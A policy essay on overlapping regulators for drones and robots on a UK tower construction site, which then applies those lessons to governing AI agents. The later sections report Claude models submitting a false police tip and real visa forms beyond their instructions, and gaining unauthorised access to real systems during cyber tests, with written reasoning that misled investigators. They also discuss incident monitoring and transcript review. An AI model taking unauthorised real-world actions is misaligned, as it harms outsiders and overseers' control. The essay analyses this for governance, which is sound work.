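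He applied the same reasoning to government, using the mathematician John von Neumann's proof that a system can be more reliable than any of its parts. *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022), a post on the defence procurement blog Acquisition Talk, reproduces the key step, in which each extra part multiplies the reliability gained so far. If an HSE inspector and a CAA inspector would each overlook a badly placed drone dock 30% of the time, and they look independently, both will miss it only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3).

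Overlap can also reveal mistakes. Landau, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), warned that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors. The Airspeeder crash supports his point, because the AAIB found faults that the CAA had missed when it approved the flights.

In a later paper, *The arrogance of optimism*, Landau and Chisholm (1988) recommended finding the failures that would be devastating and adding backups only there. A Boeing 747 has three inertial navigation systems for the same reason. On the tower, a second regulator is most useful for preventing a drone from failing above people, while one regulator is enough to check the survey firm's registration number.

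However, the tower's regulators mostly don't back each other up. Von Neumann's arithmetic applies only to parts that do the same job and fail independently. The CAA looks at the drone's route, the ICO at its camera and HSE at the work underneath, so if the ICO overlooks an unencrypted memory card, HSE is unlikely to catch it. Even during the hover, when the CAA and HSE are concerned with the same danger, both might rely on the survey firm's risk assessment. If it gave the wrong height for the scaffold, it could mislead both.

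### Overlap as an excuse

William Buzbee, an American law professor, made the opposite case in *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003). He argued that a problem can go unregulated because several bodies could deal with it. His title refers to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders overgraze a shared pasture because each gains from an extra animal while all of them share the damage. Regulators who share a problem tend to do too little about it for a similar reason. Any one that acts has to commit staff, face lawsuits and anger firms, but gets only part of the credit. If none acts, each can blame the others, and people who want protection may not know which regulator to press.

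This describes some of the tower's problems well. The CAA and HSE could have added a chapter on workplace drones to their joint guidance at any time since 2017, but they have not. A resident of the flats who objects to the drone can complain to several bodies, but has no clear way to tell which one should respond.

The political scientist Scott Sagan raised a similar worry about guards at nuclear plants. He argued that extra guards could make a plant less secure in three ways: one guard's failure could disable the whole system, guards could leave the work to each other, and managers who felt protected could take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of the three. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, reports some interview evidence of harmful side effects after American regulators tightened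 plant security in response to the September 11 attacks. But he points out that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that extra guards are useless.

In the dock example, two inspectors can each be much less careful than one attentive inspector and still do better together, provided that both look. If each relied on the other so much that each missed the bad dock 60% of the time instead of 30%, both would miss it 36% of the time, which is worse than one attentive inspector. The break-even point is about 55%, because 0.55 × 0.55 is roughly 0.3. But if each regulator assumes that the other is responsible for scaffolders under a drone, neither looks and the overlap gives no protection.

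Nobody appears to have measured how often worksite regulators rely on each other in this way. Until someone does, Landau's argument is stronger where both regulators have a specific task, such as inspecting the dock, and Buzbee's is stronger where neither does.

### Coordination instead of merger

Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, think that overlap is here to stay and that governments should manage it. They dislike the word "redundancy" because it suggests that agencies do identical work. They separate four arrangements:

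- Agencies do essentially the same job, as the two American antitrust enforcers do.
- Agencies do similar jobs for different products. The Food and Drug Administration covers most food, for example, while the Department of Agriculture covers meat and poultry.
- Agencies with different missions have to cooperate on some tasks.
- Every agency has to approve an activity, so any one of them can block it.

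The tower mostly fits the third description. HSE and the CAA duplicate little effort, but they can easily work at cross-purposes or fail to share what they know.

Freeman and Rossi give three reasons for not relying on mergers. Legislators rarely manage to pass them, presidents can't carry out large ones alone, and a merger may only move the dispute inside the new agency. After September 2001, Congress combined parts of more than forty American agencies into the Department of Homeland Security. Disputes over who investigated drug trafficking continued, and Congress's audit body warned that they could endanger officers.

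The alternatives range from consultation to jointly written rules. A rule could require the CAA to consult HSE before authorising repeated flights over an occupied building site. Requiring HSE's consent would go further, but would give a regulator with little drone expertise a veto over every flight. Joint guidance would probably do more good at less cost, because most site flights raise the same few questions.

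Written agreements between agencies have a mixed record. In 2005 Congress told the Department of Energy to coordinate permits for power lines across federal land. Nine agencies signed a memorandum the next year, but it had little effect, and applicants still had to go from one agency to the next. A second agreement in 2009 assigned lead agencies, set deadlines and created a single shared record. In food safety, more than 15 federal agencies had 71 agreements between them, according to a newspaper report that Freeman and Rossi cite, but serious gaps remained.

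They conclude that reluctant agencies may need a higher authority to insist that they cooperate, and they expect the White House to do this in the US. Britain has no obvious equivalent for drones. HSE belongs to the Department for Work and Pensions, the CAA answers to the Department for Transport, and the ICO is independent of both. A small problem such as a drone dock on a building site is unlikely to reach the Cabinet.

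Coordination can also create the gap it is meant to prevent, as the RIDDOR exemption for accidents reported to the AAIB does.

### Four ways to arrange it

Existing law offers four working designs, all of which stop short of a merger.

| Design | Duplication | Gaps | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One statute displaces another, as under section 4(b)(1) in the United States | Least | Most, because the displaced regulator can't act even if the other agency's rule is weak | Clear once a court has decided, uncertain before |
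| Regulators divide the work, as the CAA and HSE do | Low if they keep the agreement up to date | Activities the agreement doesn't foresee | Firms keep all their duties, but nobody can enforce the division |
| One body leads each case, as at sea | Low, though a separate safety inquiry may run in parallel | Fewer, because the other bodies keep their powers | A named lead for each case |
| One company answers for the automated system, as on the roads | Depends on how many regulators remain | Covers the driving software but not the place where people work | Clearest for the machine's behaviour |

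Displacement gives a firm one regulator but may leave gaps in protection, so it suits hazards that the remaining rule covers completely. Dividing the work between agencies is more flexible. Freeman and Rossi cite an American agreement from 1954 under which only one of two agencies would start proceedings over a prescription drug advertisement, unless the public interest required otherwise. A similar agreement between HSE and the CAA would reduce the risk of two prosecutions over one crash.

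### How the maritime bodies choose a leader

Ships pose much the same problem as drones, because people who aren't crew often work on or beside them. HSE shares responsibility with the Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA), which enforces ship safety law, and the Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), which investigates without apportioning blame. Their *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) sets out the three bodies' aims, but it is not legally binding and is due for review every three years. The *Operational working agreement between MCA, HSE and MAIB* (2025) gives the practical detail.

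Their main test is who controls the activity. The MCA leads on enforcement and the MAIB on accident investigation if the activity is a normal shipboard one under the master's control, or if the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act doesn't cover it. Otherwise, HSE leads. HSE also leads on diving, even when the master is in control, because diving is specialist work.

The three bodies have also settled many awkward cases in advance. The MCA's lead on passenger safety extends to the bottom of the gangway if the ship provides it, but only to the top if someone else does. The accompanying *Operational working agreement tables* show HSE leading on a mobile British oil installation at its working station, and the MCA and MAIB leading when it operates as a vessel. When the answer still isn't obvious, officials can call each other's duty numbers to decide quickly.

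The test transfers fairly well to the tower if the remote pilot takes the place of the master:

- **A motor fails in flight.** The CAA would lead on enforcement and the AAIB would investigate, because the pilot controls the flight.
- **The rotors cut a roofer's hand on the pad.** HSE would probably lead. HSE's equipment rules, including PUWER, generally don't cover a ship's own equipment, but they apply again when its use puts people other than the crew at risk.
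- **The drone falls on a scaffolder during the hover.** The CAA would lead on the flight and HSE on the work schedule, which the pilot doesn't control.
- **The pilot trips over a cable in the office.** HSE's side would lead, though a local council would probably do the work.

The UK's shipping and workplace safety bodies have already dealt with ships that have nobody on board. A human master always remains responsible for an autonomous ship, but may work from a control centre on land. Shipping law and workplace law both apply to a control centre in the UK. The MCA and MAIB lead if an incident affects the safety of the ship's operations, and HSE leads on workplace matters at the centre. The CAA and HSE could use almost the same wording for the survey firm's office.

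Other bodies can stay involved in a case after one is chosen to lead it. Sharma (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Actions Brought by the Maritime and Coastguard Agency*, notes that the MAIB's investigation often runs in parallel. An HSE leaflet tells offshore workers that they can take a safety concern to HSE, the MCA or the MAIB, so they don't have to work out who leads. The plasterers and scaffolders on the tower would benefit from similar advice.

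The arrangement still depends on officials hearing about the accident. If the AAIB never tells HSE about the scaffolder, nobody will ask who should lead.

### Making one company answerable

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 starts from the machine and asks which company should answer for its driving. Carrilho, in *UK Automated Vehicles Act*, summarises its main roles: an authorised self-driving entity for each vehicle, a "user-in-charge" and licensed operators for journeys without one. In outline, the scheme works like this:

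1. The Government decides whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and authorises it if so.
2. A company, normally the maker or software developer, becomes the authorised self-driving entity. It must have a good reputation, enough money and the ability to meet its obligations, and it remains answerable for how the vehicle drives after sale.
3. A person in the vehicle who may have to take over is the user-in-charge. That person can't be prosecuted for the way the vehicle drives itself, but must respond when it asks them to take control and remains responsible for matters such as insurance.
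4. If nobody on board can take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.
5. The Government can fine the company, and can suspend or withdraw the authorisation, urgently if necessary. Hiding safety information from the authorities can be a crime.

The Act defines "autonomous" differently. A vehicle drives autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. The tower's drone would not meet this definition, because the survey firm's employee watches each flight and can halt it.

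Automated vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The Government proposed ten principles for judging whether they meet this standard in *Automated vehicles* (2026), and its consultation closed on 9 September.

The scheme has no track record yet. The rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force* (2026). The Government's *Automated passenger service permits* puts full implementation in the second half of 2027. Important details are also unsettled. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* asked for views on insurance, sanctions, cyber security and accident investigation. Simmons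 & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* reports that the Government had not yet formally responded after the 5 March 2026 deadline.

### Would a site version work?

The Act is about public roads, so it doesn't help the electrician whom the wheeled robot knocked over. A version for work sites would make the robot's maker or supplier accountable to HSE for how it moves, for as long as anyone uses it. Ministers could probably introduce one without a new Act of Parliament, because health and safety regulations can already require a licence for particular work, as they do for removing most asbestos.

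The company would have a clear duty to deal with a bad software update. At present, the principal contractor may notice that the robot has started to pass closer to people, but it can't check whether the same thing is happening on thirty other sites. The supplier can check all of them, and HSE could order it to stop every affected robot at once. British workers could also benefit from the supplier's EU obligations, since Regulation 2026/1744 should eventually add post-sale monitoring and incident reporting to EU machinery law.

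The "careful and competent" standard in road law would be difficult to copy. Drivers share a driving test and a Highway Code, which give the standard some content. There is no similar benchmark for a scanning robot on an unfinished floor, so HSE would have to authorise the robot for specified conditions, such as level floors with guarded edges and a maximum speed.

The cost of authorisation is also harder to spread over fewer machines. If it were £500,000, a car maker that sold 50,000 vehicles would pay £10 for each, while a robot maker that sold 50 machines would pay £10,000 for each and might leave the British market. Small makers are also more likely to fail. The road scheme has a backup procedure for when a self-driving entity no longer exists, and a site scheme would need one from the start.

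The protection for users would be dangerous on a construction site. A person in a self-driving car has little influence over how it drives, but the principal contractor decides which floors the robot works on, when it works and who works nearby. If the law excused the contractor whenever the robot was driving itself, the contractor would have less reason to keep the plasterers out of its path. A version of the law for sites should therefore add the supplier's responsibility without reducing the contractor's.

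With those changes, a small scheme looks feasible for robots that move among people without fences. It would name a company in Great Britain that holds the safety data, receives incident reports and can halt every unit. The scheme matters less for drones because aviation law already names an operator, though that is usually the firm flying the drone, not the one writing its software. Contractors could get part of the benefit now by writing the same duties into robot leases.

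### How much does duplication cost?

People who favour a single regulator often assume that firms spend a lot to comply with several. The best evidence comes from the United States. In *Regulatory Fragmentation*, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025) measured how many federal agencies oversee the same issue, using the full text of the Federal Register, the government's daily record of rules and notices. Firms facing more fragmentation had higher costs and lower productivity, profits and growth. Fewer new firms entered their industries, and small firms were more likely to leave.

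Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that inconsistency between agencies did more damage than repetition. According to *Regulators and gatekeepers*, an account from Drexel LeBow, one author's university, the results are consistent with firms hiring extra staff to meet the requirements. The recommended remedy is for governments to require agencies to coordinate and write rules together.

There is less evidence from construction. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues studied Chinese projects in which private contractors worked with public bodies. They found that contractors' compliance costs rose with bureaucratic redundancy, though not linearly.

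Neither study covers drones or robots, and neither weighs the cost against any accidents that an extra regulator prevented. Although they are good evidence that duplication can be expensive, they are weak evidence that merging HSE with the CAA would pay for itself. For the tower survey, the finding about inconsistency is the most useful. The survey firm can reuse one description of its route in several documents, but it can't easily reconcile the different meanings of "autonomous", or site safety that depends on briefing workers with aviation law that still treats them as uninvolved. Regulators could publish a shared glossary for much less than a merger would cost.

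### Do gaps cause more harm than overlaps?

No published figures compare the harm from overlapping regulation of autonomous machines at work with the harm from gaps in it. The known examples suggest that overlap produces repeated paperwork, conflicting instructions about video and occasionally two penalties for one act, while a gap can leave scaffolders working under a drone because nobody has checked the schedule.

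Regulators should accept some duplication where people could be badly hurt, because an unnecessary form is less serious than a severe injury. This doesn't justify duplication everywhere, because overlapping rules can also create danger. A small firm that gives up on understanding four sets of rules may follow none of them properly.

### Would the specialists survive a merger?

A merged regulator could put drone engineers, site inspectors and privacy lawyers in the same building. Supporters can argue that these specialists would learn from each other, and that one chief executive could settle disputes that now go unresolved for years. Biber (2012), replying to Freeman and Rossi, treats the choice between combining decisions and splitting them as a permanent problem with no single solution.

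Merging HSE and the ICO could hide conflicts between safety and privacy. At the tower, an early flight protects the scaffolders but passes the flats while residents are at home. At present the two regulators can each argue their side in public. If they were merged, a manager might settle the matter in private, and the side with less influence could lose without anyone outside knowing. The ICO also has to be able to investigate public bodies, which would be awkward if it were part of one.

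Freeman and Rossi call it "highly debatable" whether the Homeland Security merger improved efficiency or effectiveness. There appears to be no measured evidence on whether inspectors' specialist knowledge survives such a merger. In 2006 Britain moved railway safety from HSE to the rail regulator, which now enforces workplace safety law on the railways as well as regulating the industry's finances. One regulator makes sense there because a railway is a distinct industry with its own land, staff and equipment, whereas drones and robots are used across many industries.

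One compromise is to give firms a single point of contact but keep the specialist regulators separate. HSE and the offshore petroleum environment regulator, OPRED, do this for major accident hazards at sea. Their joint authority is not a legal entity, and HSE acknowledges that the partners' different hourly rates lead to questions about how it recovers costs. That is a small drawback compared with the benefit of keeping both expert bodies intact.

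A regulator for autonomous machines would also need to decide which machines count as autonomous. If it used aviation's definition, the tower's drone would stay with the CAA because a person can halt it. If it used the everyday meaning, it would take over the docked drone but not an identical model that a pilot steers by hand, so two scaffolders hurt in the same way, one by each drone, would come under different regulators. The maritime test avoids most of this problem, because officials need only ask who controlled the activity and whom it put at risk.

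## What do worksites teach about governing general AI agents?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages or changing files, with limited supervision. Machinery and aviation law mostly don't apply to it because it isn't a physical machine, but it raises many of the same problems between firms as a machine on a shared worksite.

Suppose the tower is running two days late and the principal contractor tells an agent to make up the time. The agent moves a scaffolding shift to the afternoon in a subcontractor's calendar, orders plasterboard early, asks the council to close a lane and rebooks the drone flight for 14:00. Each step is sensible on its own, but together they put scaffolders under the drone, although nobody decided to put them there.

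One company trained the model, another built it into a scheduling product, and the contractor gave the instruction. The agent acted in systems owned by the scaffolding firm, the merchant, the council and the survey firm. HSE would be interested in the shift, the CAA in the flight and the ICO in the workers' rotas. On a building site, the principal contractor is still legally required to coordinate the trades, no matter what software wrote the schedule, but most places where agents work have no equivalent rule.

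### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the unintended actions of the company's Claude models into four kinds, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

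Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one of these cases. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model submitted a form suggesting that it might have information. The site marked the tip as spam, so it never reached detectives.

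The second case involved visas. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, a model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model submitted the real form on the State Department's website. The department processed none of the applications.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | A Claude model submits one visa application |
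| 18 July | Another Claude model sends the false tip |
| August | A Claude model submits 19 more visa applications |
| Late September | Anthropic discovers the incidents |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the Philadelphia police |
| 8 October | Anthropic tells the State Department |
| 9 October | Anthropic tells the White House's AI task force and publishes its report |

No general American law appears to have required Anthropic to tell the police. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. But the Act defines such incidents by death, injury or catastrophic risk, and a tip that went to a spam folder involves none of these.

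The federal demand came afterwards. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, reported that the leaders of the task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told all AI companies on 9 October to disclose incidents immediately. The leaders called this "not optional" but did not name a penalty or an enforcement mechanism. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.)

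The police called the delay unacceptable. About ten weeks passed between the submission of the tip and its discovery at Anthropic, and at most about two more before the notice. A deadline like the ICO's 72 hours, which starts when a firm becomes aware of a breach, would have shortened only the second period. Nobody was watching each of the agent's submissions the way the survey firm's pilot watches the drone. A reporting rule for agents therefore needs to come with a duty to check what they have done.

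### An operator who stays responsible

Aviation law names an operator for every drone, and the Law Commission would keep that operator responsible when nobody can intervene in a flight. AI agents need a similar rule because much of the law depends on a person's state of mind. In Pennsylvania, for example, a person commits an offence by pretending to give the police information about a crime while knowing they have none. The model that sent police a tip had no information, but a court can't convict it because it isn't a person, and nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip at the time.

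In 2024 the American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed a way round this. They described AI programs as "risky agents without intentions" and argued that courts should judge the people and companies behind them by objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable care. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act already treats the survey firm in a similar way.

The main difficulty is deciding who counts as the operator. The contractor chose the agent's task but can't inspect or repair the model, while the developer can do both but never sees the tower's schedule. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt, another law professor, compared AI agents with human ones such as employees and brokers. He doubted that the usual controls on human agents, such as incentives and monitoring, would work well on software that acts quickly, on a huge scale and for reasons that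 are hard to interpret. If the law holds only the contractor responsible, it may punish a firm that could not have done better.

The law should name two responsible parties, as a version of the Automated Vehicles Act for worksites would. The developer would answer for behaviour that recurs across customers, such as a tendency to work around obstacles. The firm that deploys the agent would answer for the task it assigns, the access it grants and the supervision it provides. The two will blame each other after an accident, but the law already deals with that in other fields. For instance, joint data controllers each owe an injured person the full amount of compensation and divide the cost between themselves afterwards.

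American policy is moving towards liability without having settled this. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflicts over who pays. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do. In a 2024 paper, he argued for strict liability for training and deploying advanced AI because he considered negligence claims too hard to prove. The drone owner's liability under section 76 of the Civil Aviation Act shows that strict liability can work alongside later claims between firms, although a falling drone is much easier to trace to its owner than a message on a web form.

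The Philadelphia police did not know that an AI had sent the tip until Anthropic told them. Drones have to display a registration number and, in many cases, broadcast their identity. In 2024, Alan Chan and other AI governance researchers proposed identifiers for AI systems. These would be hard to use on a police tip line, which may depend on letting frightened people stay anonymous. The police can't demand proof of identity from everyone without losing some real witnesses, but they could still expect agents to declare themselves. Dishonest users would ignore the rule, but the company whose agents were behind the visa forms and the murder tip would presumably have followed it.

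### A coordinator where agents meet

A building site has a principal contractor because several firms can each behave reasonably and still endanger one another's workers. Something similar happened in AI testing. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet.

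Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in tests by the same partner. The prompts in all four told the model it had no internet access. Construction law already addresses this sort of failure by making one named party responsible for confirming that the site is closed off before work starts. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards.

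Agents can also interact without anyone planning it. Suppose the scaffolding firm and the plasterboard merchant use scheduling agents too. The contractor's agent moves the shift, the scaffolders' agent moves it back, and the merchant's agent sends the lorry at whichever time it read last. Each agent has its own task, as each trade on the tower does, but nobody is responsible for what the agents do together.

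The open internet has no principal contractor, which is a serious objection to using worksites as a model for governing general AI agents. A principal contractor has authority because it controls the land. It can refuse entry to a firm that skips the induction, and everybody on the site has a contract that leads back to the client. No one can refuse an agent entry to the internet, and a website owner can exclude an agent only from their own site, if they notice it.

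A coordinator of AI agents would also have power over its competitors, whereas a principal contractor seldom competes with the electricians on site. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose shopping agent made purchases in Amazon's store for its users. Amazon objected that the agent did not identify itself, while Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying. A shop has good reasons to want agents to identify themselves, but if it also offers its own shopping assistant, it has a commercial reason to hinder rival agents.

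Appointing coordinators only in places that somebody already controls would answer both points. Test environments are the clearest case, followed by a company's own systems. The tower's contractor could keep a register of every agent that may change the site schedule, including subcontractors' agents, and require any change that moves people or flights to go through one calendar that checks for clashes. This would have caught the clash that put scaffolders under the drone. It would not stop an agent from filling in a stranger's form, which is a matter of permission.

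### Permission according to risk

Drone law requires little paperwork for a light drone flown within the pilot's sight and away from people, but a full risk assessment for a drone flown over a street. Regulators who applied this principle to AI agents would leave most uses alone and concentrate on those that could hurt outsiders.

Singapore and the EU already do some of this. Singapore's January 2026 framework for agentic AI calls on organisations to assess risks before deployment, limit them by restricting an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and decide which actions need a person's approval. The EU's AI Act also grades risk, but mostly by the provider's intended purpose for the system.

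Intended purpose is a weak guide to which rules apply to a general agent. The same software could order plasterboard in the morning, which the Act hardly regulates, and rank scaffolders by their safety record in the afternoon, which the Act will treat as high-risk from December 2027. The contractor might not notice when the agent moved into high-risk work, especially if the request was only to "sort out next week's teams".

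The best argument against graded permission is that nobody knows in advance what an agent will do. The survey firm can draw its route on a map, but an agent picks its own steps, and a series of harmless steps can have a bad result. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), an article on a small news site, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model in the Philadelphia test was never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. This list failed because somebody had to think of every act to forbid, and the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

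Aviation regulators handle this problem by grading what could happen, regardless of the plan. UK SORA counts the people inside the buffer zone, where the drone isn't supposed to go. The equivalent for an agent is everything its accounts and connections would let it do if it misread the instruction. An agent with access to random live web pages can reach police forms, hospital bookings and court filings, and its permission should reflect that.

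For the tower's scheduling agent, the grades might look like this:

| What the agent can reach | Example | Reasonable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | Compares the schedule with delivery dates | None beyond ordinary data protection |
| Changes to the contractor's own files that someone can undo | Drafts a revised programme | A log and a daily check |
| Messages, orders or bookings that affect other firms | Orders plasterboard, moves a shift | A spending limit, and approval for anything unusual |
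| Actions that could hurt people or that nobody can undo | Rebooks the drone or changes the robot's route | A named person approves each one |

Grading actions by risk also gives the manager time to read what they approve. If the agent takes 300 actions a day and the manager spends 30 seconds on each, checking them takes two and a half hours, and the manager will soon approve them without reading. If only 12 need approval, it takes six minutes. Some risky actions will be graded wrongly, but the manager has a good chance of catching the rest.

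This kind of permission would normally come from the firm itself, because no agency could authorise every agent. Outside checks make more sense for the developers. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the voluntary commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia made on 29 September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by early December the companies had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month and had set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. These auditors could do the job that notified bodies do for machinery. Makers choose and pay notified bodies too, but a member state must first approve them, and the value of the AI auditors will depend a good deal on whether anyone approves them in the same way.

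### Recorders and inquiries without blame

An agent is easier to record than a drone because its instructions, actions and much of its written reasoning are already text. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its tests. That search missed some incidents, so the next one covered about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for closer review by a Claude model. No aviation regulator could review every flight of every drone this way. But even a complete record is useful only if somebody searches it well, and the January incident went unnoticed in the files for months.

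A record of what an agent wrote isn't enough to establish why it acted, and it can mislead an investigator in a way that a drone's log of motor speeds can't. In July, Anthropic concluded that its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, as their written reasoning stated. It withdrew that conclusion after more thorough tests, and now thinks the models tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue the task.

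Independent investigators can help here. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR's position resembles that of the AAIB, but the AAIB has legal powers to summon witnesses and keep the wreck, while METR had access because Anthropic agreed to it. A less willing company could have refused.

Federal guidance now covers some of the same ground as accident reporting. In October 2026 three agencies issued voluntary advice on handling incidents that occur while companies train and test advanced agents. They were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Hoefer sets out the main definitions:

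- In a **control incident**, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected.
- A **control near-miss** is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The agencies also ask companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, look for root causes and strengthen their controls before restarting. Counting near-misses improves on British worksite rules, under which a robot that hits a ladder without hurting anyone probably goes unreported.

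Of the two October cases, the visa applications look like a control incident under these definitions, because the model was supposed to stay in the practice copy. The murder tip is harder to classify. If the instructions allowed form submissions, the model arguably broke no limit that its operator had set, even though the complaint came from the police. Similarly, a drone can injure a scaffolder while meeting every condition of its authorisation. A definition based on the operator's controls can miss harm to outsiders that the operator never thought to forbid.

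The strongest objection to compulsory recording is that the reports could be used against the companies that write them. Hoefer points out that a frank account of what failed, and of when engineers knew, would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Companies will therefore write less, or let their lawyers write the reports. Eastland (2026) reported in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* that in November, officials from the task force recommended that agencies ease liability to encourage disclosure.

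Aviation law offers a narrower solution. It protects what a pilot tells the AAIB but leaves HSE free to gather its own evidence. A similar rule for AI agents would protect what engineers tell an independent investigator but let courts see the underlying transcripts. Easing liability in general would remove the penalty without creating an investigator, so the public might learn a little more, but injured people would lose a remedy.

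### Which regulator leads?

The October incidents involved a city police department, a federal department and a White House task force. Curi and colleagues name the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the Office of Personnel Management and a Pentagon undersecretary as the task force's co-chairs, and the Director of National Intelligence as the administration's lead on AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force started work in mid-October. The task force assigned the Pentagon undersecretary to design a process for companies to report incidents. Meanwhile, NIST and the two security agencies created their own channels for reporting control incidents and near-misses. The administration may let the industry set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities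 for White House AI task force*.

The task force's leaders also refer to a memorandum of understanding, but it is with the AI companies, while the CAA and HSE signed theirs with each other. A developer whose agent had interfered with a hospital's booking system could learn from the American memorandum that it must report the incident, but not which agency would investigate.

Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum could do this work. It brings together the ICO, the communications regulator Ofcom, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, and it has asked businesses about agentic AI. It is well placed to deal with an agent that buys insurance or compares prices, but HSE and the CAA aren't members, so the tower's scheduling agent falls outside it.

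A sceptic would say that a written agreement can't keep up. The CAA and HSE haven't added a chapter on workplace drones since 2017, even though drones belong to a recognisable industry. Agents can be used in any sector, and an agreement that tried to list every combination would be out of date by the time it was signed.

The maritime agreement suggests a way to avoid the list, since its test is who controlled the activity. For agents, that test may point to both a developer in California and a deployer in Leeds, so a second test is needed, based on who was harmed. The regulator of the harmed activity would lead, such as the CAA for a disrupted flight or the ICO for leaked rotas, and a technical body such as NIST or Britain's AI Security Institute would advise on the model. Reports would go to one address, which would forward each to whoever needs it. Forwarding should be compulsory because,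 as the RIDDOR exemption shows, a report that satisfies one authority can leave another uninformed.

### Official frameworks compared

None of the main official approaches to agents uses all five worksite arrangements.

| Approach | Legal force | Who answers | Main limitation for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO report on agentic AI, January 2026 | Not formal guidance, but explains data protection law that already binds | Controllers and processors | Applies only when the agent handles personal data |
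| Singapore's framework for agentic AI, January 2026 | Voluntary | Developers, deployers and users each have a share | Nobody has to check compliance |
| US federal incident practices and NIST standards work, 2026 | Voluntary; the task force calls reporting compulsory | Mainly developers | The incident practices cover training and testing more than everyday use |
| EU AI Act | Binding, in stages | Model developer, system provider and deployer | Grades most systems by intended purpose |

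The ICO's report states that organisations remain responsible for the personal data their agents handle. It also warns against giving an agent a purpose so broad that it can justify collecting almost any data. The purpose "win back two days" is that broad.

Singapore's framework is the most practical for a firm deciding what to do right away, because it covers access rights, approval points and training for the people who use agents. It most resembles a construction phase plan, except that a principal contractor who ignores such a plan commits an offence and a firm that ignores the framework does not.

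American standards work concentrates on technical infrastructure. In February 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began an initiative on standards for agents, and another part of NIST asked for comments on how agents should prove their identity and authority. Those standards could eventually give the police a way to recognise an agent, but they don't determine who is liable for it.

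The EU AI Act doesn't mention agents by name, but two sets of its rules can cover them. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess systemic risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, while high-risk rules will apply to particular uses. *Ahead of the Curve* (2025), from the think tank The Future Society, argues that the Act can govern agents if model developers, system providers and deployers share its duties. The rules are weakest when an agent of modest ability does something harmful in a use the Act doesn't list. The murder tip would probably be such a case, since it caused no death, serious damage or disruption of critical infrastructure.

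### Where the comparison breaks down

Much of the law governing a worksite depends on its having a fixed location. Someone controls the gate, inspectors know where to go, and English law clearly covers an English site. But in the Philadelphia case, a company based in California ran a test that reached a police website in Pennsylvania. If an agent on a server in Ireland, working for a British contractor, had altered a German supplier's records, authorities in all three countries might have had a claim to jurisdiction. The EU AI Act and data protection law both reach some firms outside Europe, so the usual difficulty will be that several authorities each have partial jurisdiction. The tower also has several regulators, but they can all visit it.

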